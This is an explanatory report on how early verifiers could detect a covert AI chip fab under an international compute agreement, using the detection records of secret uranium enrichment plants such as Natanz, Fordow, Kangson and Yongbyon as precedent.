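# Detection lead time for secret chip fabs and enrichment plants

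## The two kinds of plant and the dates to compare

Detection lead time is the interval between the day outsiders learn of a secret plant and the day that plant has made enough of its product to matter. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors have to find a hidden bomb programme while someone can still stop it. It now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Several research groups have drafted international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems, largely by controlling compute, the processing power of the specialised chips on which such systems train and run. A government that signed such an agreement could cheat by secretly building a fab, a factory that makes chips. The verifier, which might be an international inspectorate or a rival state using its own intelligence services, would have to discover the fab before it had made enough chips to matter.

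A private supply of chips would bypass many of the drafts' provisions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require parties to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent, the compute of a single Nvidia H100 chip. This monitoring would miss a covert fab's chips because they would not be sold.

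Specialists doubt that anyone could build a secret chip fab today. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to be covert, probably for some years yet, though this becomes less certain as the amount of compute that counts as dangerous falls. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a covert chip supply chain "very difficult" and think that international rules plus whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. Neither judgement includes a date of detection, which matters because detecting a fab in its second year is worth far more than detecting it in its ninth. Dates are available for uranium enrichment plants, because states have built them in secret and outsiders have found them.

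### How a centrifuge plant enriches uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Weapons-grade uranium contains 90% or more. Uranium-235 and the heavier uranium-238 behave identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how operators feed uranium hexafluoride, a gas, into a hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, and a slow circulation inside the cylinder carries the lighter ones to the top, where a pipe draws them off.

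A single machine enriches uranium only slightly. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in its product stream is 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in its waste stream, a figure called the separation factor. Engineers therefore connect machines in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow. Even with first-generation machines, 30 to 40 stages in series reach weapons grade.

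The standard measure of the effort is the separative work unit (SWU). For a plant that splits a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, with uranium-235 fractions x_F, x_P and x_W, the separative work is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x/(1 − x)]

and the masses are in kilograms. Suppose the plant starts with 8 tonnes of natural uranium and draws off 28 kg at 90%, which holds 25 kg of uranium-235. The waste then contains about 0.4%, and the formula gives roughly 4,700 SWU. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, round this to 5,000 SWU for one significant quantity, the amount at which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) no longer rules out a bomb. The figure moves with how thoroughly the operator strips the waste. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards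 for Achieving Timely Detection*, gets 5,422 SWU from 5 tonnes of natural uranium and 4,021 SWU from 11 tonnes, so an operator with plenty of uranium can finish sooner.

Most of the work of enriching uranium goes into the first few per cent. Goldston and colleagues estimate that an operator who starts with ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 5%, needs only about 1,200 SWU. A state with a declared civilian plant can therefore shorten the secret part of the job by three quarters if it can divert the fuel.

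A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, enough for one significant quantity annually, is small. Cochran quotes an estimate that it would need under 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor, and his figures imply about a thousand machines of the second Pakistani type. It also starts quickly, because each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas and can flush it out in less than an hour. A working cascade therefore settles at its new enrichment level within hours or days. After that, the time needed to make enough material for a bomb depends almost entirely on the number of machines running.

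### How a fab makes an AI chip

A centrifuge plant repeats one operation thousands of times, while a fab carries out hundreds of different operations in a fixed sequence. A fault in any of the fab's operations can ruin the chips.

*How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the process starting with the design, which takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip. Specialists turn the design into photomasks, which work like stencils. The fab takes a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across, deposits a layer of material on it and coats that with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the mask onto the coating. Developing the coating leaves a pattern of gaps, through which the fab etches the layer underneath. Other machines polish the surface flat, clean it and implant traces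 of foreign atoms to change the silicon's electrical behaviour. The fab repeats this cycle until the transistors are complete, then continues it to build the layers of metal that wire them together.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A new fab with poor yield can process wafers from start to finish and still produce almost no working chips, so the first finished wafer is a poor indicator of success.

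The finished wafer usually goes to a different site, where machines cut it into individual chips and test them. An AI chip then needs advanced packaging, which places it on a shared base beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. An H100 carries six of these stacks, though most versions use only five. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and a single company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. A covert fab that made perfect processors would still have no usable AI chips until its owners found memory and packaging, either from a hoard or from more secret plants, so the date to compare is the one for the whole supply chain.

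### Three dates and a subtraction

Any estimate of lead time needs a start, a detection event and a first meaningful output. Each of the three can mean several things.

The start might be the government's decision to build, the ground-breaking or the installation of the first production tools. Years can separate them.

Detection has four levels: suspicion, location, confirmation and public disclosure. The verifier first suspects a programme, perhaps because someone has been buying odd quantities of a specialised part, then locates a site, then confirms what the site is for with evidence good enough to act on. Public disclosure may follow long after an intelligence service has privately reached its conclusion. The levels can also occur in a different order, since a satellite can photograph a building years before any analyst has a reason to wonder about it. Estimates use different levels,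 often without making this clear. For example, the AI Futures Project has estimated how much compute China could divert before a deal "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", a phrase that a commenter quotes under the project's post *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). That estimate uses the confirmation level. The amount diverted before the first suspicion would be smaller, since suspicion comes earlier.

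Output, finally, might mean the first working unit or some larger amount that changes what the owner can do. With those choices made, the arithmetic is short:

lead time = date of first meaningful output − date of detection

A positive result means that detection came first. A negative one means that the verifier learned of the plant only after it had delivered.

In an invented example, a government decides to build a fab in January 2030, breaks ground in January 2031 and installs tools in January 2033. The fab produces its first working AI chips in January 2034, and by January 2036 it has made the amount of compute the parties had agreed to treat as significant. The verifier reaches each of the four levels on the dates below.

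| Detection level | Date | Lead time if output means the first working chips | Lead time if output means the significant amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a programme | July 2032 | +1.5 years | +3.5 years |
| Location of the site | July 2033 | +0.5 years | +2.5 years |
| Confirmation of its purpose | January 2035 | −1 year | +1 year |
| Public disclosure | July 2036 | −2.5 years | −0.5 years |

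The lead time for the same plant with the same history can range from three and a half years of warning to detection two and a half years late, depending on which dates one compares. Two analysts could therefore correctly quote very different figures from the table.

When the calendar dates are known, the formula for lead time doesn't need the plant's start, but the start matters in forecasts. A forecaster has no dates for a plant that does not exist yet, and has to use how long other plants took to deliver and how long they stayed hidden. Lead time is then the first duration minus the second, and both must be counted from the same start. The invented fab takes five years from ground-breaking to the significant amount and stays unconfirmed for four, so its lead time is one year. If the forecaster instead takes the delivery time from an industry source that counts from tool installation, it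 falls to three years. Subtracting the same four years, which are still counted from ground-breaking, then wrongly gives a lead time of minus one year.

Warning is only worth having if someone can use it. Wood and colleagues put the purpose of nuclear inspection as detecting forbidden work early enough for political intervention to stop it, and intervention takes time:

useful warning = lead time − time needed to confirm the finding, decide and act

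If governments need nine months to decide and act after confirmation, they have three months to spare in the case of the invented fab. Counting from suspicion gives the same answer, because the lead time of three and a half years has to cover two and a half years of confirming as well as the nine months. Counted this way, useful warning depends much less on the chosen level than lead time does. However, an official who has just become suspicious does not know how long confirmation will take.

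Whether an inspection system looks successful can depend on which output is used to measure lead time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the IAEA's older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared nuclear facilities, but that every weapon programme behind them was discovered or abandoned before it had developed a weapon. That record looks worse if lead time is measured to the first enriched uranium than if it is measured to the first bomb.

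### The nuclear precedent

The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has long used explicit numbers for quantity and time. According to Cochran, a group of outside experts recommended them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

The quantity is the IAEA's "significant quantity", which the 2022 edition of the *Safeguards Glossary* defines as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more) and 8 kg for plutonium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, so neither is the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

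The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes on substitute metals and prepared the rest of the device. It leaves out transport and final assembly. Under the glossary's 2001 edition, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, at least in states where the IAEA has not concluded that nothing is hidden. The glossary then sets timeliness goals, which are the target times for detecting a diversion.

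| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals govern how often inspectors visit material that a state has declared, and they set no deadline for finding a secret plant. But the same reasoning gives a natural definition for enrichment plants: a plant reaches meaningful output on the day it has made one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Conversion then takes only a few weeks, compared with the years it takes to build the plant.

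Cochran's criticism of the scheme is relevant to any AI version. The scheme sets a one-month detection goal for material that a state can convert in about a week, so the bomb parts could be ready before detection. He considers the conversion estimate realistic, since by his reconstruction Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even detection on the seventh day would leave too little time for the IAEA's staff to write their report, let alone for diplomats to apply pressure, so lead time might be positive while useful warning was still negative. Cochran also thinks the significant quantities for weapons-usable material are about eight times too large, and correcting them would bring every output date forward. Although these numbers are disputed, analysts who use the same ones will be dating the same event.

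### Why compute has no significant quantity

Nobody has agreed on a corresponding amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, and found that four set no threshold. The other four would limit the total number of operations used to train a model, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. A thousand H100s running at their full theoretical speed would pass the lowest limit in about twelve days and the highest in about thirty years.

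One problem is that the thresholds above are meant to guard against different dangers. A deeper problem is that the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change, while the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient training methods. A threshold fixed when an agreement is signed would be too lax a few years later. The units also differ. A fab adds processing speed, while the thresholds count total operations, so the date on which a covert fab reaches one depends on how long its owner is willing to run the chips. Any counterpart to conversion time would also have to include the time needed to install the chips in servers, find the electricity and finish the training run.

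The two products also differ in how much of each matters and how long it stays useful. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 is enough for one bomb, which is enough to change a state's position, and the material keeps for decades. A single AI chip makes no such difference. By the figures IAPS collects, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 chips, and Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. A covert fab's output therefore becomes more significant gradually, with no obvious threshold. Chips also fall behind newer designs. IAPS cites an estimate that the performance of AI chips doubles every 28 months, and at that pace a fab that spent five years making one design would end up with chips less than a quarter as fast as the newest. The older chips would still run as well as when they were made, so the gap matters only if everyone else's chips have kept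 improving. An agreement strict enough to make a covert fab worth building might prevent that improvement.

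## How long secret enrichment plants ran before they were found

The evidence on secret enrichment plants is good enough to fill in the three dates, though often only to within a few years. This section counts output from a plant's first enriched uranium, because that date is easier to establish than the date of the first significant quantity. In a large plant the two dates are close, since 20,000 SWU a year yields a significant quantity in about three months. Detection is harder to date because governments usually learned that a state wanted to enrich uranium years before they learned where it was doing so. Each case therefore needs one detection date for the programme and another for the plant. Where only the public disclosure is on record, its date is the latest by which outsiders knew.

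### Natanz

Iran launched its centrifuge programme in 1985, and foreign agencies suspected it within about a decade. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Natanz Facility* (2003), Western intelligence sources saw Iran try repeatedly in the early 1990s to buy balancing machines and test equipment from European countries. The IAEA spent a week inspecting sites in Iran in 1992 and found no evidence of a weapon programme. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones* (2025) records that a CIA official told Congress in October 2000 that Iran was trying to develop the means to make highly enriched uranium.

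Work on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz probably began in 2000, though that date is approximate because the Carnegie Endowment took it from another organisation's fact sheet. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, announced that a front company was concealing a secret nuclear facility there. Commercial satellite photographs confirmed the site in December. In February 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited and saw a pilot plant for 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant for more than 50,000, both under construction.

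Iran fed uranium gas into the first centrifuge at Natanz on 25 June 2003, ten months after the plant was exposed. It did not report enriching uranium to 3.6% until April 2006. The lead time was therefore ten months if measured to the first use of gas, or three years and eight months if measured to the enriched product. The exposure itself accounts for much of the longer figure, because Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003 under pressure from Britain, France and Germany and fed no more gas into the Natanz machines until February 2006. Had the plant stayed secret, Iran would not have had that reason to stop. About 160 machines were ready in the spring of 2003, with parts for another thousand, and Iran planned to finish the facility in 2005.

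Iran had enriched some uranium before anyone exposed Natanz. Between 1999 and 2002, its engineers ran undeclared tests at the Kalaye Electric Company, in a suburb of Tehran, and reached 1.2% enrichment. The lead time would be negative if measured to this first enrichment, but the tests had no military value. By December 2007, the commercial plant at Natanz had produced only about 75 kg of low-enriched uranium gas. Iran Watch later calculated that one weapon would require 427 kg of gas enriched to 5%.

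Iran was not clearly breaking its inspection agreement by building in secret. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the agreement then required Iran to declare a new plant to the IAEA only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. Material entered this plant in June 2003, so the declaration was due in late December 2002. The opposition group's announcement came only about four months before that deadline.

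### Fordow

Sources disagree most about when construction began on the second Iranian plant, which lies inside a mountain about 20 km north of Qom. Iran told the IAEA that it began in 2007. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), written soon after the first inspection, puts the start between 2002 and 2004, with work resuming in 2006. The best evidence is a set of Iranian documents that Israel seized in early 2018. Albright, Pabian and Stricker use them in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* to date the start to as early as 2002, when the site belonged to a military programme to build five nuclear warheads.

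The military designers meant Fordow to take uranium already enriched to about 3% elsewhere and raise it to weapons grade. Starting with enriched uranium would roughly triple the plant's yearly output. Expected production was enough for one or two weapons a year, according to a document in the archive. After 2003 the military passed the site to Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation, which kept it secret.

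On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France jointly revealed the plant. American officials said that day that their agencies had followed the site for several years, and Albright and colleagues write that Western intelligence did not find it until several years after 2003. Together these statements suggest a discovery around 2006 or 2007, some four or five years after digging began, though neither gives a year. The agencies had found a suspicious tunnel complex, but according to Albright and colleagues, they did not learn of the military project behind it until they saw the archive in 2018.

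When inspectors arrived at Fordow in October 2009, the plant held no centrifuges, and American intelligence did not expect enrichment to start before 2010. Iran began enriching there, under inspection, around January 2012. The lead time was a little over two years from public disclosure and perhaps five from private discovery. As at Natanz, exposure changed what followed. If the American estimate was right, Fordow could have begun enriching within months of the announcement had it been left undisturbed.

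It helped that the inspectors saw the plant before it was finished, because specialists can tell what a cascade is for from its pipes. One hall had pipework that fitted Iran's declaration that it would make reactor fuel. In the other, workers were tearing out the pipes and cutting away rock to make room for larger feed equipment. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens to heat the uranium. Several inspectors concluded that Iran was hurriedly converting a hall designed to make weapons-grade uranium, since a hall designed for highly enriched feed needs smaller tanks than one fed with natural uranium. Two weeks later all the pipes were gone, so a verifier who came a month after the inspectors would have had much less evidence. Albright and colleagues find the inspectors' conclusion the most convincing but acknowledge that not everyone accepted it.

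### The converted workshop at Yongbyon

Outsiders suspected North Korea's programme for about nine years before any of them saw a plant. In late 2001 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was trying to buy large quantities of centrifuge materials. *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen, 2020) cites purchases from around 2002 and 2003 that might have supplied 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges. In December 2002 the CIA warned in a public estimate that the country could be making two uranium bombs a year by mid-decade. By 2007 no one had located a plant, and the agency had downgraded that assessment.

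North Korea revealed its enrichment plant itself on 12 November 2010, when officials at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to a control room above a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker had expected a small research facility (Hecker 2010). His hosts told him that the centrifuges were running and had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. They were supposed to make reactor fuel, but Hecker calculated that the hall could be rearranged to produce 30 to 40 kg of bomb-grade uranium a year.

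The invitation was partly an accident. According to Crail's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, staff at Yongbyon had mentioned the plant to Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, earlier that month. Foreign ministry officials in Pyongyang were surprised that he knew. Pritchard told them that nobody would believe the plant was peaceful unless inspectors, or at least Hecker, saw it.

Hecker's North Korean hosts said construction had started in April 2009, the month in which North Korea expelled the inspectors and American officials who had been monitoring the complex. *North Korea from 30,000 feet* (Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin, 2012) checks that date against a satellite image from 3 June 2009, in which the building looked the same as it had in April. The image shows only the outside, so workers may already have been gutting the interior. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon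 Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* dates the renovation to summer 2009. Either way, North Korea turned an old fuel-rod workshop into a 2,000-machine plant in about a year and a half. Satellites photographed the renovation in November 2009, but much of the work took place under existing roofs, and the plant still astonished Hecker a year later.

That speed suggested there was another plant. In September 2009 North Korea's envoy to the United Nations announced that experimental enrichment had succeeded. Milonopoulos and colleagues point out that the Yongbyon building could not have been ready by then, so the enrichment must have happened at an undeclared site. Hecker came to believe that the machines had run elsewhere before North Korea installed them at Yongbyon.

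The date of first output is uncertain too. Hecker could not confirm that any centrifuge was turning. 38 North notes that his hosts' word "operational" need not mean that the plant was running. It judges from the supporting equipment that the first hall could have begun enriching gradually in 2012. A second hall of similar size followed in 2015. The lead time for the first hall is therefore between zero and about two years, and by Hecker's figures, producing a significant quantity would have taken another eight to eleven months. Any lead time depended on North Korea's decision to show the plant to a visitor.

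### Kangson

While the CIA was reporting those purchases in 2001, workers were building a hall near an expressway a few kilometres outside Pyongyang. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) made the site public. Satellite pictures show farmland there in 2001, a hall about 50 by 110 metres under construction in April 2002, and a finished exterior by January 2003. Jeffrey Lewis, whose team at the Middlebury Institute located the site, took the lack of snow on the new roof that winter as a sign that the plant might already have been running.

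An American intelligence source told The Diplomat that the United States noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear purpose until 2010. By this account, American agencies took about six years to notice a large walled compound on the edge of the capital, then three more to connect it with a programme they had been following since 2001.

The public could not find the site for another eight years. Albright writes in *Revisiting Kangsong* (2018) that he discussed it with government officials for several months before revealing its suspected existence that May. Press reports then gave the name that American intelligence used, which turned out to be the colonial-era name of the town of Chollima. Lewis's team searched the area and eliminated other large buildings, partly by checking which ones North Korea's leaders had been filmed visiting. The remaining hall had no recorded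 visit, and its roof stayed free of snow in eight winter images from 2017 and 2018 while the roofs around it turned white. Even so, Lewis said his team could not tell whether the building was an enrichment plant.

Some specialists thought Kangson was not an enrichment plant. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that the hall was probably a workshop for centrifuge parts. The hall appeared to lack the air conditioning that centrifuges need, which is visible in satellite images of Yongbyon and Pakistan's Kahuta plant. Its windows suggested an upper floor, which would be odd for centrifuges because they stand on concrete pads weighing hundreds of kilograms. Governments watching the site had also seen no deliveries of uranium cylinders, though a plant of that size should have needed 40 to 60 a year. A source familiar with American intelligence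 told Reuters at the time that the evidence for enrichment was not conclusive (*Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*).

Later evidence has mostly supported the view that Kangson is an enrichment plant. In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges, and NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) matched them to Kangson. The argument from missing deliveries has weakened because 38 North's own later study of Yongbyon found that the known plant there should have handled 300 to 400 cylinders after 2012 and that nobody had seen one move. The argument about the upper floor has also weakened because, according to the IAEA, a newer North Korean plant that closely resembles Kangson has centrifuges on both floors. The agency now refers to Kangson as an operating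 enrichment facility.

None of this establishes the date of first output. If Lewis is right about 2003, the United States began to suspect the site seven years late, and the public learned of it fifteen years late. But the bare roof is weak evidence, since builders were still working inside that January and may have been heating the hall. North Korea had enriched uranium somewhere by the announcement of September 2009, and if it did so at Kangson, the United States was still up to a year late. Counting from the first significant quantity instead of first output would hardly change these delays, because the hall has room for 5,000 to 6,000 centrifuges, which at 4 SWU each could produce a significant quantity about every three months.

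The delay affected estimates of North Korea's arsenal. In 2017 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, estimated that the country had enough material for at least 60 weapons and was adding enough for 12 more each year. The Diplomat reports that this estimate was based on the assumed output of Kangson and Yongbyon together. An analyst who knew only about Yongbyon would have missed a plant that, by one American estimate, produced twice as much.

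### Iraq before 1991

Foreign agencies noticed one Iraqi enrichment programme and missed a larger one. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Iraqi purchasing in Europe in the 1980s led analysts to suspect that Iraq was making progress on centrifuges. They were right, but the centrifuges were years from use. Iraq planned to have a 500-machine cascade running in 1996.

Iraq's most advanced enrichment effort used electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned. Large magnets bend a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter ions follow a tighter curve into a separate collector. Iraq built a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, in the late 1980s and began a near-copy at Ash Sharqat, farther north. The first separators at Tarmiya started running in 1990. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya during the Gulf War in early 1991 without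 knowing what it was.

The war, rather than intelligence, led to the plants' discovery. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors wide powers, and a defector told American officials about the programme. In late June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks hauling separator parts away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the programme in early July. By then Tarmiya had made well under a kilogram of slightly enriched uranium, and Ash Sharqat had made none. Detection came about a year after first output but long before Iraq had produced a significant quantity.

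Electromagnetic separation needs far more electricity than centrifuges, and Nuclear Engineering International ranks it as harder to hide. Iraq still managed to hide it, probably because hardly anyone was looking for a method that seemed obsolete. The equipment also attracted less attention abroad because export controls focused on newer technology.

### Pakistan, Argentina, India and Libya

Pakistan's plant at Kahuta is the clearest case of early detection that failed to stop a programme. Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in about 1972. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, brought home European centrifuge designs in 1975, and the Dutch government opened an investigation that year. Construction at Kahuta started in 1976. By April 1979 the United States knew enough about the plant to cut off aid, but Kahuta still produced enriched uranium in the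 early 1980s. Western agencies later estimated Pakistan's enrichment capacity at 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, or two to three significant quantities.

Argentina hid its enrichment plant better. Construction began at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, in 1978. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas seeps through many porous barriers in series. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had mastered enrichment there, which surprised American intelligence. By Argentina's account, then, the plant was not detected before it first enriched uranium. India's centrifuge plant at Rattehalli, near Mysore, has run since about 1990, but it is unclear when foreign agencies first identified it.

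Libya never built an enrichment plant. It became interested in enrichment in the early 1980s, but a European expert failed to produce a working centrifuge for it. In 1997 it received 20 assembled machines from an unnamed supplier and parts for 200 more. It then ordered 10,000 of a better design, which began to arrive in December 2002. American and British intelligence uncovered the programme and negotiated its end a year later, when Libya had bought nearly everything it needed but assembled very little. IAEA inspectors who examined the components in January 2004 found them still boxed.

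### North Korea's newest plant

Outsiders found North Korea's most recent enrichment plant faster than any other in the record. CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon* (2025) uses satellite images to show that workers began digging the foundations in mid-December 2024. On 9 June 2025, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board about a new building at Yongbyon with dimensions and features like Kangson's. Private analysts had found the site independently. In *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* (2025), Lewis and Lair wrote on 10 June that they had already been monitoring it, and they published details from an image taken on 10 April, when a roof covered the central hall.

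Analysts therefore took six months at most to become suspicious. The site was in the most closely watched nuclear complex in the country, and its builders had reused a floor plan that analysts knew. The new building measures about 48 by 120 metres, compared with 50 by 115 at Kangson. Analysts would have had much less to recognise if the hall had been a different shape and in an industrial town.

Confirmation took longer and relied on photographs that North Korea itself released. On 3 June 2026, state media published a photograph of Kim at a "newly commissioned" plant without saying where it was. Grossi told the IAEA board on 8 June that the interior matched the new building (Davenport, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, 2026). An IAEA report of 28 August identified the building as an enrichment plant after analysts compared satellite images with the state's photographs (ExchangeMonitor,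 *IAEA*, 2026). The building could hold up to 28 cascades (Reuters, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). The plant was suspected about a year before it was commissioned, but confirmation came no earlier than commissioning.

The plant adds a lot of capacity. VERTIC, a verification research organisation, estimates that North Korea can now perform about 90,900 SWU a year across its known sites. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) gives VERTIC's corresponding figure for weapons-grade uranium as 375 kg a year, roughly thirteen significant quantities.

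North Korea has kept expanding its enrichment sites. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* reports that an annex at Kangson dates from 2024 and showed signs of operation from January 2026. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that North Korea built another extension at Yongbyon between mid-September and late October 2026, and that Grossi described it publicly in November. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and monitors the construction through satellite images and published material.

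A possible third location, Kusong, has been under suspicion for a decade. In 2016 an American research institute, citing an unnamed official, reported that an aircraft factory there might once have held up to 300 centrifuges. South Korea's unification minister named Kusong as an enrichment site in March 2026, and Washington protested and partly suspended intelligence sharing. The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kusong comes into spotlight* (2026) treats that response as a hint that American agencies may agree with him. Neither government has confirmed the site. Such suspicions can be wrong. CSIS cites Kumchang-ni, a North Korean tunnel complex that American officials suspected of nuclear work in 1998. Inspectors visited the next year and found no nuclear facility.

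### Iran since the strikes of 2025

In a reversal of the usual order of detection, the IAEA learned of one Iranian enrichment plant from Iran itself and has yet to locate it. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day. That day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iranian nuclear sites, which the United States later joined. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency states that it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the strikes targeted.

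Inspection in the rest of Iran is partial. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors were back at many of the sites the strikes had missed. They have not returned to the bombed sites, and a new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In a mid-2026 board document, the IAEA (2026) complained that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year.

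Before the strikes, Iran held 408.6 kg of uranium gas enriched to 60%, which would shorten the time a secret plant needs to make weapons-grade material. Iran Watch calculates that a plant the size of Fordow, with 3,132 modern centrifuges, would need 496 days to make enough for five bombs from natural uranium, but only 15 days from the 60% stock. A plant with a third as many centrifuges, in a space of about two and a half basketball courts, would take 45 days from the same stock. These times begin once the cascades are ready, so almost all of the warning would have to come while Iran was building the plant.

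Iran may already have the centrifuges for a secret enrichment plant. The IAEA has not monitored Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021, and if Iran made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites, it had over 1,300 spare by mid-2025. Iran Watch thinks hiding a new site would still be risky because Israeli intelligence had deeply penetrated the programme before the strikes.

### The dates side by side

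The lead times below run from the identification of a particular plant to its first enriched uranium. If a government privately discovered a plant in one year and the public learned of it in another, the table gives both years. The dates for Natanz and Fordow include delays that followed exposure.

| Plant | Work began | Programme suspected | Plant identified, and how | First enriched uranium | Lead time |
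|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 2000 | Early 1990s | August 2002, opposition group | First gas June 2003; 3.6% reported April 2006 | +10 months to first gas; +3 years 8 months to reported product |
| Fordow | 2002–2004 | Early 1990s | Around 2006–2007, Western intelligence; public September 2009 | About January 2012 | About +5 years private; +2 years 3 months public |
| Yongbyon, first hall | April to summer 2009 | 2001 | November 2010, shown to Hecker | November 2010 at the earliest; perhaps 2012 | 0 to +2 years |
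| Kangson | 2001 | 2001 | 2010, US intelligence; public 2018 | Unknown; perhaps 2003, or by 2009 | −1 to −7 years private; −9 to −15 years public |
| Yongbyon, new building | December 2024 | Already known | June 2025, satellite images | About June 2026, if commissioning meant enrichment | About +1 year |
| Tarmiya | Late 1980s | 1980s, centrifuges only | Mid-1991, defector and inspectors | 1990 | About −1 year |
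| Ash Sharqat | Late 1980s | 1980s, centrifuges only | Mid-1991, after the war | None | No output |
| Kahuta | 1976 | 1975 | By April 1979, foreign intelligence | Early 1980s | Positive, probably a year or more |
| Pilcaniyeu | 1978 | Unclear | November 1983, announced by Argentina | By November 1983, on Argentina's account | Zero or negative |
| Libya | No plant built | By 2003 | Programme ended December 2003, after US and UK investigation | None | No output |
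| Isfahan | Unknown | Already known | Declared June 2025; exact location still unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

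## What the enrichment record can and cannot prove

Outsiders identified four of the table's nine plants with usable dates before those plants enriched any uranium: Natanz, Fordow, Kahuta and the new building at Yongbyon. That share is not a reliable estimate of how often verifiers detect a secret plant before it starts enriching, because of how the nine plants came to be on the list.

The record omits any plant that was never found, and each of those would be a detection failure. Baker has some reasons to think that few old secrets remain. A state that builds bombs for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about them, and a change of government can expose a secret programme. But Israel and South Africa were both slow to announce theirs. South Africa revealed only in March 1993 that it had built and then dismantled a handful of weapons, according to RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear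 Weapons Development* (2016). Because such disclosures take time, Baker's reasons make it unlikely that a large bomb programme from the 1970s is still secret. They have little bearing on a plant begun five years ago.

Late public disclosure biases the record in the opposite direction, making verifiers look slower than they were. American intelligence suspected Kangson eight years before the public heard of it. The recorded detection date for Natanz may also be too late. Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence tipped off the IAEA about the plant before an Iranian opposition group, which usually gets the credit, exposed it.

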